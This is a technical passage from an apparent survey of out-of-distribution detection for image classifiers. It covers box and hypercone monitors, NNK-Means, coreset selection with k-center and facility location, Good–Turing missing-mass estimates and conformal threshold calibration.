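Both scores depend on the predicted class, which may be unreliable when the network is unsure. Yahiaoui and colleagues therefore also test a weighted version, which averages the scores for all classes using the softmax probabilities as weights. If a network gives 60% to "dog" and 40% to "cat", and the counts are 10 and 30, the weighted score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18.

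#### What each part contributes

The first comparison varies how many convolutional layers the boxes cover. The figures are AUROCs for the unweighted count.

| Layers monitored | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature vector only | 92.5% | 90.0% | 83.5% | 79.6% |
| Plus last convolutional layer | 92.9% | 90.3% | 84.7% | 77.7% |
| Plus last two (default) | 94.5% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
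| Plus last three | 95.2% | 90.8% | 90.0% | 77.1% |
| Plus last four | 95.5% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 76.2% |

On CIFAR-100, adding ranges from two convolutional layers raised far-OOD AUROC from 83.5% to 88.0% but lowered near-OOD AUROC from 79.6% to 77.5%. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that earlier layers respond to edges, colours and small textures. House numbers and close-ups of surfaces differ from the training images in these features, but photographs of other everyday objects do not. For near-OOD images, the additional ranges mostly add violations unrelated to the class. A designer who expects new kinds of familiar-looking objects may prefer to use the feature vector alone.

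They recommend combining all the summaries, though the combination was not always best. On CIFAR-10, using only the shares of positive responses gave a score of 95.8% for far-OOD images, compared with 94.5% for the combination. On CIFAR-100, using only these shares was the worst choice for near-OOD images, at 72.1%. Changing which summary forms the clusters shifted the scores by at most 1.4 percentage points.

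The effect of adding clusters depended on how many images each class had. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images per class, more clusters improved detection of both near- and far-OOD images. On CIFAR-100, with 500 per class, more clusters slightly reduced near-OOD detection. Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute this to unreliable extremes in small clusters. That fits the calculation above, in which a new ID image falls outside one in twelve of a box's ranges by chance when the box contains 23 images. Extra clusters changed almost nothing under single linkage, which merges clusters by their closest members and often creates elongated ones. K-means did worse than complete linkage.

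The violation count had a higher AUROC than the violation distance in five of eight comparisons across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet, usually by less than one percentage point. Weighting by class probability helped more when there were many classes. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, it raised the count's AUROC from 91.8% to 95.1% on far-OOD images and from 75.5% to 78.6% on near-OOD ones, while the CIFAR-10 results barely changed. On CIFAR-100, it reversed the drop in near-OOD AUROC caused by the convolutional layers, bringing it to 80.0%. This gain comes partly from softmax confidence, so it doesn't show that the boxes themselves fit better.

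Yahiaoui and colleagues compared these variants on the same OOD collections they used in their final test, and did not use the tuning outliers that the benchmark provides. The differences between variants are therefore useful for understanding how the method works, but are weaker evidence of how well the default will do on new kinds of images.

Building the boxes for CIFAR-100 took 60 seconds: 46 to run the network on the training images and 14 to cluster them. Running the network on the whole test set took 4 seconds, and scoring took another 0.8. The 2,200 boxes are stored as 4,400 lists of bounds, while a nearest-neighbour detector that uses the same variables stores 50,000 lists, one for each training image.

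### Hypercones

Boxes line up with the feature axes, whatever direction the data spread in. *Hypercone Assisted Contour Generation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vapsi, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) instead covers each class with hypercones, which are cones in more than three dimensions. The cones start at the class mean and point towards the class's training images.

Let $\mu_c$ be the mean feature vector of class $c$. Each training image $z_j$ of the class defines one cone:

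1. Its axis runs from the class mean to the image, $a_j=z_j-\mu_c$.
2. Its opening angle $\theta_j$ is the angle between this axis and the direction of the $k$-th nearest training image of the same class, with nearness measured by angle.
3. Its preliminary length is $b_j=m_j+2s_j$, where $m_j$ and $s_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances from $\mu_c$ to the ID images inside that angle.

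A new image $z$ fits the cone if

$$\frac{(z-\mu_c)\cdot a_j}{\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert\,\lVert a_j\rVert}>\cos\theta_j\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert}{b_j}\le\lambda,$$

where the threshold $\lambda$ lets 95% of ID images pass. The alarm sounds if the image fits no cone of any class. Suppose that a cone with an opening angle of 20° contains three ID images, at distances of 4, 5 and 6 from the class mean. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation 0.8, so the preliminary length is 6.6. An image 10° from the axis and 9 units from the mean has a ratio of 1.36. With a threshold of 1, it falls outside this cone. An image 40° from the axis doesn't fit it at any distance.

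The length can vary with direction, so the outline of a class can be irregular. But the cones have no inner limit. For the eight references on a circle, the class mean is the empty centre, and the cones cover every direction. A point near the centre would therefore have a ratio close to zero and count as clearly in-distribution.

Vapsi and colleagues compared cones with 14 other detectors on five OOD collections, using networks trained contrastively on CIFAR-100. The table gives the average FPR95 for networks of 18, 34 and 50 layers. Of the other detectors, SSD+, a Mahalanobis-type method, did best on the two smaller networks, and SCALE, which rescales the network's activations, did best on the largest.

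| Network | k-NN | Best alternative | Hypercones |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 60.5% | 54.1% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 56.5% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 46.3% | 41.8% | 36.1% |

With the largest network, hypercones had an average FPR95 of 76.1% on three near-OOD collections, compared with 82.4% for the best alternative, so they still missed about three quarters of the OOD images. When the OOD images came from CIFAR-10, hypercones did worse than plain softmax confidence, missing 84.9% of them compared with 81.0%.

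Pointing the cones' axes in random directions raised FPR95 by 14.4 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and by 64.4 on CIFAR-10. A very small $k$ also hurt performance, because narrow cones leave gaps. Once $k$ was large enough, FPR95 rose only slowly as $k$ increased further.

These results are less convincing because Vapsi and colleagues set the lengths of the cones using the training images and the ID test images together, grouped by class. The same test images also determine the 95% threshold, so they are not new to the detector. In practice, the cones would be set without future images, and more of those images might fall outside them. A clean test would set the lengths with training images alone.

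The cones also save no memory compared with a nearest-neighbour detector, because every training image contributes an axis. The average time per image was still only 4.5 milliseconds with the 50-layer network.

### NNK-Means

NNK-Means (non-negative kernel means) replaces the training examples with a smaller set of learned ones and checks how well a few of them can rebuild a new example. *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression* (Gulati, Dong and colleagues, 2024) applies it to OOD detection in text. The calculation can be applied to any feature vectors, but the paper's experiments include no images.

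The learned examples are called atoms. For a new vector $z$, the method finds the $k$ nearest atoms $d_1,\dots,d_k$ and solves

$$E(z)=\min_{w_i\ge0}\Big\lVert z-\sum_{i=1}^k w_i d_i\Big\rVert^2.$$

A large error $E$ means that the new vector is unusual. $E$ resembles the hull distance, except that it uses only nearby atoms and their weights need not add up to one.

The nearest-neighbour example used the unit-length images P (0.72, 0.69) and Q (1, 0). If the atoms are (0.80, 0.60) and (0.60, 0.80), weights of 0.59 and 0.42 rebuild P with no error apart from rounding. Q lies outside the angle between the atoms, so its closest reconstruction has a weight of 0.80 on the first atom and zero on the second. This gives (0.64, 0.48) and an error of 0.36² + 0.48² = 0.36. The method forbids negative weights because a negative weight on the second atom would allow it to rebuild Q perfectly.

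The general version replaces dot products with a similarity function $K$, called a kernel. Its score is

$$\tfrac12\,w^\top K_{S,S}\,w-w^\top K_{S,z},$$

where $K_{S,S}$ holds the similarities between the chosen atoms and $K_{S,z}$ their similarities to the new vector. With unit-length vectors and ordinary dot products, this equals half of $E(z)$ minus a constant, so both scores rank examples in the same order.

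Training alternates between two steps. The first finds the weights that best rebuild each training example from its nearest atoms, and the second adjusts the atoms to reduce the total error. Because each example is rebuilt from several atoms, the method can represent the same data with fewer atoms than ordinary k-means, which assigns each example to one centre. Gulati and colleagues add a version that starts with many atoms, discourages the use of rarely chosen ones, and deletes those that no training example still uses.

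The main result is that the method needs less storage and time than k-NN. On CLINC150, a collection of short user requests sorted by intent, 2,000 atoms replaced 15,000 training examples, and scoring the test set took 0.6 seconds instead of 7.0. AUROC was 98.2%, compared with 97.9% for k-NN. On news posts with half the topics withheld, k-NN was slightly better, at 81.4% against 81.0%. In another test on news posts, with three quarters of the topics withheld, the pruned version kept fewer than 100 atoms without losing AUROC compared with 2,000.

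Learning separate atoms for each class helped slightly in some tests, but Gulati and colleagues' program processed the classes one at a time, so scoring CLINC150 took 86 seconds. The atoms can rebuild vectors that lie in a gap between them, so a small reconstruction error does not prove that any training example was close.

### Storage, cost and empty space

The table compares the shapes for $n$ references with $m$ features each. $B$ is the total number of boxes, and $M$ is the number of atoms.

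| Shape | What it stores | Cost of testing one image | Empty space it encloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | All $n$ reference vectors | A quadratic program over $n$ weights | Every hole and gap between references |
| Mahalanobis ellipsoids | One mean per class and one $m\times m$ matrix | About $m^2$ multiplications per class | Any part of the ellipsoid that the class does not fill, including a hollow centre |
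| One box per class | $2m$ bounds per class | At most $2m$ comparisons | The class's whole hull, plus the corners around it |
| Clustered boxes | $2mB$ bounds | At most $2m$ comparisons per box of the predicted class; all $B$ boxes if weighted by class probability | The corners and gaps inside each small box |
| Hypercones | $n$ axes, angles and lengths, plus the class means | About $nm$ multiplications to compare the image with every axis | The inner part of every cone, down to the class mean |
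| NNK-Means | $M$ atoms | About $Mm$ multiplications to find the nearest atoms, then a small problem with $k$ weights | Gaps between neighbouring atoms |

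## How many reference points to keep and how far apart

A coreset is a small subset that stands in for the full training set. Keeping only a coreset saves memory and search time, but if it leaves gaps, the detector will wrongly flag ordinary images that fall into them as out-of-distribution.

### Three measures of coverage

Let $S$ be the set of references and $d(x,s)$ the distance between an ID image $x$ and a reference $s$. Three numbers describe how well $S$ covers the data:

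- The covering radius is the largest distance from any ID image to its nearest reference, $\max_x\min_{s\in S}d(x,s)$.
- The average distance is the mean, over all ID images, of $\min_{s\in S}d(x,s)$.
- The minimum spacing is the smallest distance between any two references.

A designer usually wants the first two to be small and the third to be large, so that no two references are redundant, but these aims conflict. Suppose eight ID images have a single feature, with the values 0, 1, 4, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 20, and the detector may keep two of them.

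| References kept | Why this pair | Covering radius | Average distance | Minimum spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 20 | Largest spacing | 10 | 4.9 | 20 |
| 4 and 20 | Smallest covering radius | 6 | 3.1 | 16 |
| 1 and 9 | Smallest average distance | 11 | 2.4 | 8 |

The image at 20 is unlike the other seven. The covering radius is the largest distance from any image to its nearest reference, so reducing it means using one of the two references for the image at 20. The average distance is lowest when both references are used for the other seven images, even though the image at 20 is then 11 units from its nearest reference.

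### How the number grows with dimension

Li, Qin and colleagues give a rule of thumb for two features in *Geometry over Density* (2026). If the data occupy a region 20 units wide and the references are 1 unit apart, 20 × 20 = 400 references fill it. With $d$ features, the same spacing requires $20^d$ references.

| Features | References at spacing 1 | Largest distance to a reference |
|---|---|---|
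| 2 | 400 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 1.12 |
| 10 | 10 trillion | 1.58 |
| 64 | about $10^{83}$ | 4.00 |

The last column gives the covering radius, $\sqrt d/2$, which is the distance from the corner of a grid cell to the reference at its centre. It grows with $d$ even though the spacing stays at 1, so keeping it fixed would take even more references than the second column shows.

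Real detectors need far fewer references than it would take to cover the whole feature space, because images do not fill it. If the data lie along a curve 20 units long, about 20 references at spacing 1 are enough, however many features the vectors have. If the data form ten tight clusters, ten references may be enough. Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, measures this kind of effective dimension by the largest number of sample points that can fit inside one ball of radius $r$ while staying more than $r$ apart from one another. In a plane, this number is at most five. In $d$ dimensions, Maurer proves only that it is at most $3^d$, which grows quickly. But the number depends on the data, and Maurer constructs infinite-dimensional data for which it is still at most five.

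Training the classifier helps produce such clusters because it pulls images of the same class together in feature space. This is likely one reason Sun and colleagues needed only a random 1% of ImageNet's training images, about 12 per class. On the ordinary network, their detector let through 54.3% of OOD images with this sample and 54.7% with the full set.

### From gaps to false alarms

The simplest distance detector flags a new image as out-of-distribution when it lies farther than $\gamma$ from every reference. Its false alarm rate is the probability that a new ID image falls outside all the balls of radius $\gamma$ around the references, which Maurer calls the missing mass. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025) defines the coverage of a subset as the complement, the probability of falling inside at least one ball. A detector with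 97% coverage therefore has a false alarm rate of 3%.

Increasing $\gamma$ raises the coverage but lets more OOD images through. Every reference is an ID image, so the detector is certain to flag an OOD image that lies farther than $\gamma$ from all ID images. It may miss one that lies closer. Halving $\gamma$ therefore halves the distance beyond which detection is guaranteed, but to keep the same coverage, the references must be half as far apart. On a grid, this takes 4 times as many references in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten.

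#### Estimating the uncovered probability

If the references are a random sample of ID images, we can use them to estimate the missing mass without any new images. The method, called Good–Turing estimation, goes back to Alan Turing's codebreaking team in the Second World War. Suppose a traveller has seen six zebras, three elephants and one lion. One of the ten sightings was of a species seen only once, so the estimated chance that the next animal is a new species is 10%.

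For images, "seen only once" becomes "with no other reference within $\gamma$". If 30 of 1,000 references have no other reference within $\gamma$, the estimated false alarm rate is 3%. This estimate treats each reference in turn as a new image and checks whether any of the other 999 lies within $\gamma$. On average it is slightly too high, because 999 references cover a little less than 1,000 do. Maurer proves that this bias is at most $1/n$ for $n$ references, or 0.1 percentage points here.

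The random error can be larger. If the 1,000 checks were independent, the typical error would be about half a percentage point. They are not, since neighbouring references affect each other's results, and Maurer's guarantee has to allow for the worst case. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is no more than

$$\frac1n+\sqrt{\frac{3}{n\delta}}.$$

At 95% confidence, this is 25 percentage points for 1,000 references and 3.5 for 50,000.

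A one-sided version gives a more useful guarantee for small sets. With the references in the random order in which they arrived, let $T$ be the fraction of the last $m$ that lie farther than $\gamma$ from every earlier reference. Maurer shows that the missing mass exceeds $2T+t$ with probability at most $e^{-mt/(4(e-2))}$. If 18 of the last 500 references lie that far from every earlier one, then $T$ is 3.6%, and the false alarm rate is at most 2 × 3.6% + 1.7% = 8.9% with 95% confidence.

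#### Where the estimate fails

The Good–Turing estimate fails for references chosen for their spacing. In the example with eight images, the references 0, 10 and 20 cover all eight within 5 units. But each reference is 10 units from the next, so the estimate with $\gamma=5$ is that 100% of images are uncovered. For a chosen subset, the designer has to measure the uncovered rate on separate calibration images. Separate images are also safer when the references come from the classifier's training set, because training can draw their features closer together than those of new images.

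In many dimensions, a single reference can also change the false alarm rate from nearly 1 to zero. Maurer considers points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1, plus a small probability of a point at the centre. When the number of dimensions is very large, random points on the surface are nearly at right angles to one another and so about 1.41 apart. With $\gamma=1.2$, a few thousand references on the surface cover almost none of it, but one at the centre covers everything because it is within 1.2 of the entire sphere. Maurer uses this case to prove that no method can reliably estimate the false alarm rate averaged over all possible reference samples. The Good–Turing estimate still works for the actual sample, because it drops to zero together with the true rate as soon as the sample includes the centre point. Scaling every feature vector to unit length rules out this particular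 case, since no vector can then lie at the centre.

### Three ways to choose the references

Random sampling is the simplest method because it needs no distances. *LUMIN* (2026), a paper on detecting visual defects, notes that a uniform sample can be drawn in one pass over the data. But random sampling doesn't guarantee anything about the covering radius, and it easily misses rare kinds of image. If 1% of ID images show a dog in snow, the probability that 100 random references include none of them is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. With 300 references, it is 5%. Moser and colleagues report that random subsets are competitive on large, redundant collections but tend to fall behind when they keep less than a tenth of the data.

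#### k-center greedy selection

The k-center problem is to choose a given number of references with the smallest possible covering radius. (The $k$ here is the number of references, unrelated to the $k$ of a nearest-neighbour score.) Finding the exact answer is impractical for large collections, so most programs use a greedy method:

1. Start with any image.
2. Find the image farthest from its nearest reference, and add it to the references.
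3. Repeat until the set is full.

Starting from 0, the method picks 20 and then 10. With 0 and 20, the covering radius is 10, compared with the best possible 6 for two points. Adding 10 reduces the radius to 4.

The greedy method's radius is at most twice the smallest radius possible with the same number of references. Suppose the method has picked $k$ references and the farthest remaining image is at distance $R$ from the nearest one. The method always picks the image farthest from its current references, so the $k$ references and this image are all at least $R$ apart. With any other choice of $k$ references, two of these $k+1$ images share a nearest reference, and by the triangle inequality at least one of the two is $R/2$ or more away from it.

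Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used k-center selection to decide which images people should label next. They noted that it handles outliers poorly and proposed a robust version that may leave a limited number of images uncovered. In the example, if the method may ignore one image, it can drop the one at 20 and keep 1 and 9. The covering radius of the remaining seven images is then 3.

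#### Facility location

Facility location minimises the average distance instead. The name comes from the problem of placing warehouses to minimise customers' average journey. A greedy version adds, at each step, the image that lowers the average distance most. In the example, 7 and 8 tie for the first pick, with an average of 4.4. If the first pick is 8, the next is 1, which lowers the average to 2.5, close to the best possible 2.4.

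Facility location selection takes more computation than k-center selection. To pick 100 references from 50,000 images, greedy k-center computes 50,000 distances per pick, or 5 million in total. A straightforward facility location program compares every candidate with every image, which is 2.5 billion pairs before the first pick. Both methods need features for the whole collection first, while random sampling needs them only for the images it keeps.

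### UFCOD: a hundred references in two dimensions

UFCOD, Li and colleagues' detector, avoids the growth with dimension by reducing each image to two numbers. The numbers come from a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and is normally used to generate new ones. UFCOD uses no classifier, and it uses the same diffusion model for every task. That model was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels.

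1. Add noise to the image at ten levels of strength. At each level, let the model predict the noise.
2. Square all the predicted values and add them up. This is the "path energy".
3. Square the changes in the prediction from each level to the next, and add those up. This is the "dynamics energy".
4. Compare the resulting pair of numbers with those of the references, which facility location has selected from the ID images: 150 for CIFAR-10, 100 for SVHN and 80 for CelebA.

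Li and colleagues argue that the model's predictions are larger and more erratic for images unlike the ID data. They support this with a heuristic argument and experiments, and acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof. The heuristic argument assumes that the model was trained on the ID images. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN it was trained on faces, so only the experiments support the claim for those two datasets.

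The score is a soft minimum of the distances $d_i$ to the references:

$$s=-T\log\sum_i e^{-d_i/T}$$

When $T$ is small, the score depends almost entirely on the nearest reference, and a larger $T$ gives the others more weight. Li and colleagues use $T=0.5$, which gives an image at distances 1.0, 3.0 and 3.0 from three references a score of 0.98. If the second distance is 1.2 instead, the score falls to 0.74, because a second nearby reference is further evidence that the image is ordinary.

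The 80 to 150 references are fewer than the 400 in the rule of thumb, but the data fill only part of the region. For CIFAR-10, the standard deviations of the two energies are 1.82 and 0.94. A rectangle extending two standard deviations either side of the mean on each axis covers about 27 square units, so 150 evenly spaced references there would be about 0.4 units apart.

#### Results

The table gives AUROCs for the 12 pairs of datasets.

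| ID images | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 96.5% | – | 54.7% | 88.3% |
| SVHN | – | 99.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| CelebA | 100.0% | – | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

UFCOD's average AUROC is 93.7%. DiffPath, an earlier detector that also uses a single diffusion model but needs the full ID training set, averages 93.1%. UFCOD does better than DiffPath on five pairs and worse on six. The other detectors average below 60%, but they were trained on CIFAR-10 even when the ID images were house numbers (SVHN) or faces. When one of them, LMD, was trained on SVHN instead, it separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 99.4%, compared with 97.3% for UFCOD.

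Most of these pairs are easy, since faces, digits and textures look nothing alike. On the one near-OOD pair, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, UFCOD scores 54.7%, barely better than guessing. (One passage in the paper gives 77.4%, but the main results and the discussion of limitations both give 54.7%.) An ordinary nearest-neighbour score that Li and colleagues tried on six features from the same diffusion model reached only 59.3%. More references would not help much, because photographs of everyday objects get similar energies whether or not their class is known, so the two groups overlap however densely the references cover the plane.

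Computing the two energies takes about 0.1 seconds per image, roughly ten times as long as the whole nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues takes for an ImageNet image. All the experiments used 32-by-32-pixel images.

#### Comparing the selection methods

Li and colleagues also varied the selection method while keeping the features fixed, using a score that gives no extra weight to close references. K-means++ picks images at random but favours those far from earlier picks. Herding picks images that keep the subset's average close to that of the full set. The figures are AUROCs.

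| Selection | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 79.2% | 94.4% | 86.8% |
| K-means++ | 80.2% | 94.1% | 87.3% |
| Facility location | 80.3% | 95.3% | 87.8% |
| k-center greedy | 80.7% | 80.4% | 80.6% |
| Herding | 79.7% | 93.2% | 86.5% |

The k-center method had the highest score on CIFAR-10 but did very poorly on SVHN. Li and colleagues attribute the poor result to outliers, which k-center selection picks first. This explanation fits how the algorithm works, but they did not test it by removing the outliers and rerunning the selection.

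Their formula for facility location minimises the expected (average) distance to ID points, not the maximum distance, as they write. K-center selection targets the maximum. The distinction matters here because a few outliers can determine a maximum while hardly affecting an average.

Facility location improves on random sampling by only one percentage point, and it requires a larger pool of ID images to choose from. A user with only 100 images cannot select among them, so the random sampling row is a better estimate of what that user can expect.

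### Evidence from other tasks

K-center selection has worked well in factory inspection. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, which looks for defects by comparing small patches of a product photograph with patches from flawless products. A few hundred photographs yield some 200,000 patch vectors, according to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), which still builds on PatchCore. Greedy k-center selection keeps a small fraction of these vectors, and projecting the vectors randomly to fewer dimensions first makes the selection faster.

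Roth and colleagues found that random sampling loses information when it keeps very little of the data. On artificial data with several clusters, it missed some entirely. PatchCore reached an AUROC of up to 99.6% on MVTec AD, a standard inspection benchmark. This benchmark suits k-center selection because the reference photographs are uniform and someone has checked that the products in them have no defects, so an unusual patch is probably a legitimate variation.

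For street scenes, which are more varied, *Far Away in the Deep Space* compared random sampling, greedy k-center selection and k-center selection within each class, using networks that label every pixel. The reference sets had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 vectors. The best method depended on the network and the size of the set, and all three performed similarly once the set was large enough. K-center selection within each class did slightly better overall. Only random sampling needed little enough computation to try with a million references, and detection was still improving at that size.

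*Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* (Equilbey, 2026) is about training classifiers, so it bears on OOD detection only indirectly. It examines the theory behind k-center selection of images to label. The theory bounds a classifier's error in terms of the covering radius. On handwritten digits, a smaller covering radius did not consistently go with a smaller gap between the loss on all images and the loss on the labelled ones. Subsets with a small average distance, chosen with a greedy method close to facility location, gave higher accuracy than random ones.

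Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, trained classifiers on subsets from 11 selection methods. On Tiny ImageNet, k-center selection had an average rank of 7.1, behind random sampling at 3.6 and herding at 1.6. When they counted selection time toward a fixed time budget, a simple strategy such as random sampling or training on the full dataset for fewer rounds did best in all 16 budgets they examined on two datasets. Herding spent at least 95% of its selection time processing the full dataset, so keeping a smaller subset saved almost none of that time.

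The extra computation for selecting references matters less in OOD detection. Much of it went into training a separate network to guide the selection, and a detector already has a classifier that can do this. The designer also selects the references only once, and the shorter search then saves time on every later image. The better argument for random sampling is that the alternatives have improved on it very little for whole images.

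### Choosing k and the size of the set

For the $k$ in their nearest-neighbour score, Sun and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 and selected these:

| Reference set | References | Per class | Best $k$ | $k$ as a share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 0.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 500 | 200 | 0.40% |
| ImageNet | 1.2 million | 1,200 | 1,000 | 0.08% |
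| ImageNet, random 1% | 12,000 | 12 | 10 | 0.08% |

In the two ImageNet rows, the best $k$ scales with the size of the set. The ball that reaches the $k$-th neighbour contains a share $k/n$ of the references, so removing 99% of the references at random and dividing $k$ by 100 keeps the ball's size and the score about the same. The estimate becomes noisier, though, because it depends on 10 neighbours instead of 1,000.

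The best value of $k$, as a share of the reference set, also gives a rough lower limit on the size of the set. On CIFAR-10 the best share was 0.1%, which requires at least 1,000 references because $k$ cannot be less than 1. With 100 references, even $k=1$ is 1% of the set. The limit is only a guide, because the best share varies between tasks. In the street scenes of *Far Away in the Deep Space*, $k=3$ was close to the best value, and the default set had 100,000 references, a share of 0.003%.

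Large values of $k$ cause false alarms for rare kinds of image. If only five references show dogs in snow and $k$ is 10, the tenth neighbour of a new picture of a dog in snow is always some other kind of image. The Good–Turing estimate can account for this by counting, for $k=10$, the references that have fewer than ten others within $\gamma$.

Adjusting $k$ to the size of the reference set works only for random subsets. The distance to the $k$-th neighbour measures how common similar images are, but only if common kinds of image also supply more of the references. K-center selection spaces its references evenly, so a region with thousands of ID images may get no more references than a region with one.

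### When outliers make wide spacing harmful

If a reference lies far from the other ID images, the detector treats the region around it as familiar. In the example with eight images, suppose a new OOD image lies at 19 and a new ID image at 7.

| References | Score of the OOD image at 19 | Score of the ID image at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 20 (smallest covering radius) | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 9 (smallest average distance) | 10 | 2 |

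With the first pair, the detector ranks the two images the wrong way round. No threshold can correct that.

Outliers do more damage when they make up a larger share of the references. Suppose 50 of 50,000 training images are outliers. A random sample of 100 will contain 0.1 of them on average. K-center selection, also choosing 100, may take all 50 before it fills smaller gaps among the ordinary images, so half of the references would be outliers. The same 50 matter less in a much larger reference set, which may be why the selection methods gave similar results on street scenes once the sets were large.

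Raising $k$ protects a random reference set from a single outlier, but protects it less when the references are far apart. With references at 0, 10 and 20, an OOD image at 19 is 1 unit from its nearest reference and 9 from the second. An ID image at 9 has the same two distances, so neither $k=1$ nor $k=2$ can separate the two images.

Outliers are harmless if no OOD images resemble them, and useful if they represent rare but legitimate images that will appear again. Wide spacing is therefore risky when the reference set is small and the collection contains mislabelled or damaged images, some of which resemble OOD images.

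Chest X-rays can meet all three conditions. In *How Low Can You Go?*, Meissen, Getzner and colleagues (2023) trained anomaly detectors on a few selected normal images. Their automatic method fits a mixture of bell curves to the feature vectors and keeps the image closest to the centre of each curve, so it covers the main groups and avoids the extremes. For detecting signs of pneumonia on one collection of X-rays, 25 images selected this way gave an AUROC of 79.2%, compared with 78.0% for the full set of normal images. The worst single images to train on were labelled "normal" but showed severe deformities, access tubes or implants. One of the researchers, who was not a radiologist, picked 25 clear, well-centred X-rays by eye, which gave 81.0%.

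On cleaner collections, discarding images did not help in the same way. With CIFAR-10, the automatic selection of 25 images reached 94.9%, while the full set reached 96.6%. Staying too close to the typical image can also hurt performance. On MVTec AD, Meissen and colleagues compared their method, which covers the different groups of images, with one that keeps the images that work best individually. The second method tended to choose screws lying in similar directions, and its average AUROC over all the products was 93.5%, compared with 98.4% for theirs.

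If the unusual X-rays are left out of a detector's reference set, the detector will tend to flag new ones like them. Meissen and colleagues consider this desirable, because a classifier is also more likely to misread such images. Under the definitions used for testing, each of these flags is still a false alarm, and a hospital where many patients have implants would get a lot of them.

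## Setting the alarm threshold

A detector raises an alarm when an image's score exceeds a threshold that the designer chooses. The usual method, the quantile rule, is to score a calibration set of ID images and set the threshold at the 95th or 99th percentile of those scores. About 5% or 1% of new ID images should then set off the alarm. The rule needs no OOD images and works for any score, including a neighbour distance, a hull distance or a count of box violations.

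### Why the references cannot calibrate themselves

Computing the percentile on the reference set itself, as a designer with few images may want to do, makes the threshold too low because each reference is at distance zero from its own stored copy. Suppose eight ID images have a single feature with values 0, 1, 4, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 20, and all eight are used as references. If the score is the distance to the nearest neighbour, each image scores 0, so the threshold is 0 and any new image that is not an exact copy sets off the alarm. With the distance to the tenth neighbour as the score, the error is harder to notice. Each reference counts as its own first neighbour, so its score is the distance to the ninth other image, and the threshold is somewhat too low.

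Leave-one-out scoring removes each reference from the set before scoring it. The eight scores are then 1, 1, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 10, and a threshold of 3 lets seven of the eight images through. The share of references scoring above a given threshold is the Good–Turing estimate that Maurer analyses. A nearest-neighbour detector only needs to look up one extra neighbour for each reference. A hull detector must solve a new quadratic program each time, and a box monitor must recompute the bounds of the box.

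Leave-one-out scoring can still set the threshold too low if the references are training images, because training can draw their features closer together. A separate calibration set solves both problems if it hasn't influenced anything else. For this reason, *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) uses two calibration sets. The first is used during training to create artificial outliers with scores between the 95th and 99th percentiles, and the second is saved for setting the final thresholds.

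### Conformal p-values

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for outliers with conformal p-values*, treat the alarm as a statistical test. With calibration scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, a new image $x$ with score $s(x)$ has the conformal p-value

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

A new image's p-value is the share of images, counting the new one and the calibration images, that score at least as high as the new one. If 24 of 999 calibration images do so, the p-value is 25/1,000, or 2.5%. The alarm sounds when the p-value is at most a chosen level $\alpha$. With 999 calibration images and a level of 1%, the threshold is the 990th calibration score in ascending order. With fewer than 99 calibration images, the p-value is always above 1%, so the alarm can't sound at that level. Papernot and McDaniel's "credibility" is nearly the same quantity, with counts of disagreeing neighbours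 as scores. The p-values in p-DkNN instead come from tests of whether one class is closer than another.

The guarantee requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally probable. Independent images from one source satisfy this condition. If the new image is ID, exchangeability makes its score equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 positions when it is sorted with the 999 calibration scores. It sets off the alarm only if it lands in the top ten, so the probability of a false alarm is 10/1,000, or 1%. Ties can only raise the p-value, so they can only make false alarms rarer. The scores don't have to follow any particular distribution.

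### How much one calibration set can be off

The 1% false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. A particular set may contain unusually few high scores, which makes the threshold too low for as long as the detector uses it. Bates and colleagues give the exact distribution of the resulting false alarm rate when scores have no ties. With 999 calibration images and a 1% target, it is a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 990, which has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points.

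| Calibration images | Average false alarm rate | Standard deviation | Range for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 0.99 points | 0.0% to 3.7% |
| 999 | 1% | 0.31 points | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 9,999 | 1% | 0.10 points | 0.8% to 1.2% |

With 999 images, about 46% of calibration sets produce a false alarm rate above 1%. A designer who wants to be 95% sure of staying at or below 1% has to raise the threshold from the 990th score to the 995th. That halves the average false alarm rate to 0.5%, but the detector will miss more OOD images.

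### No promise about detection

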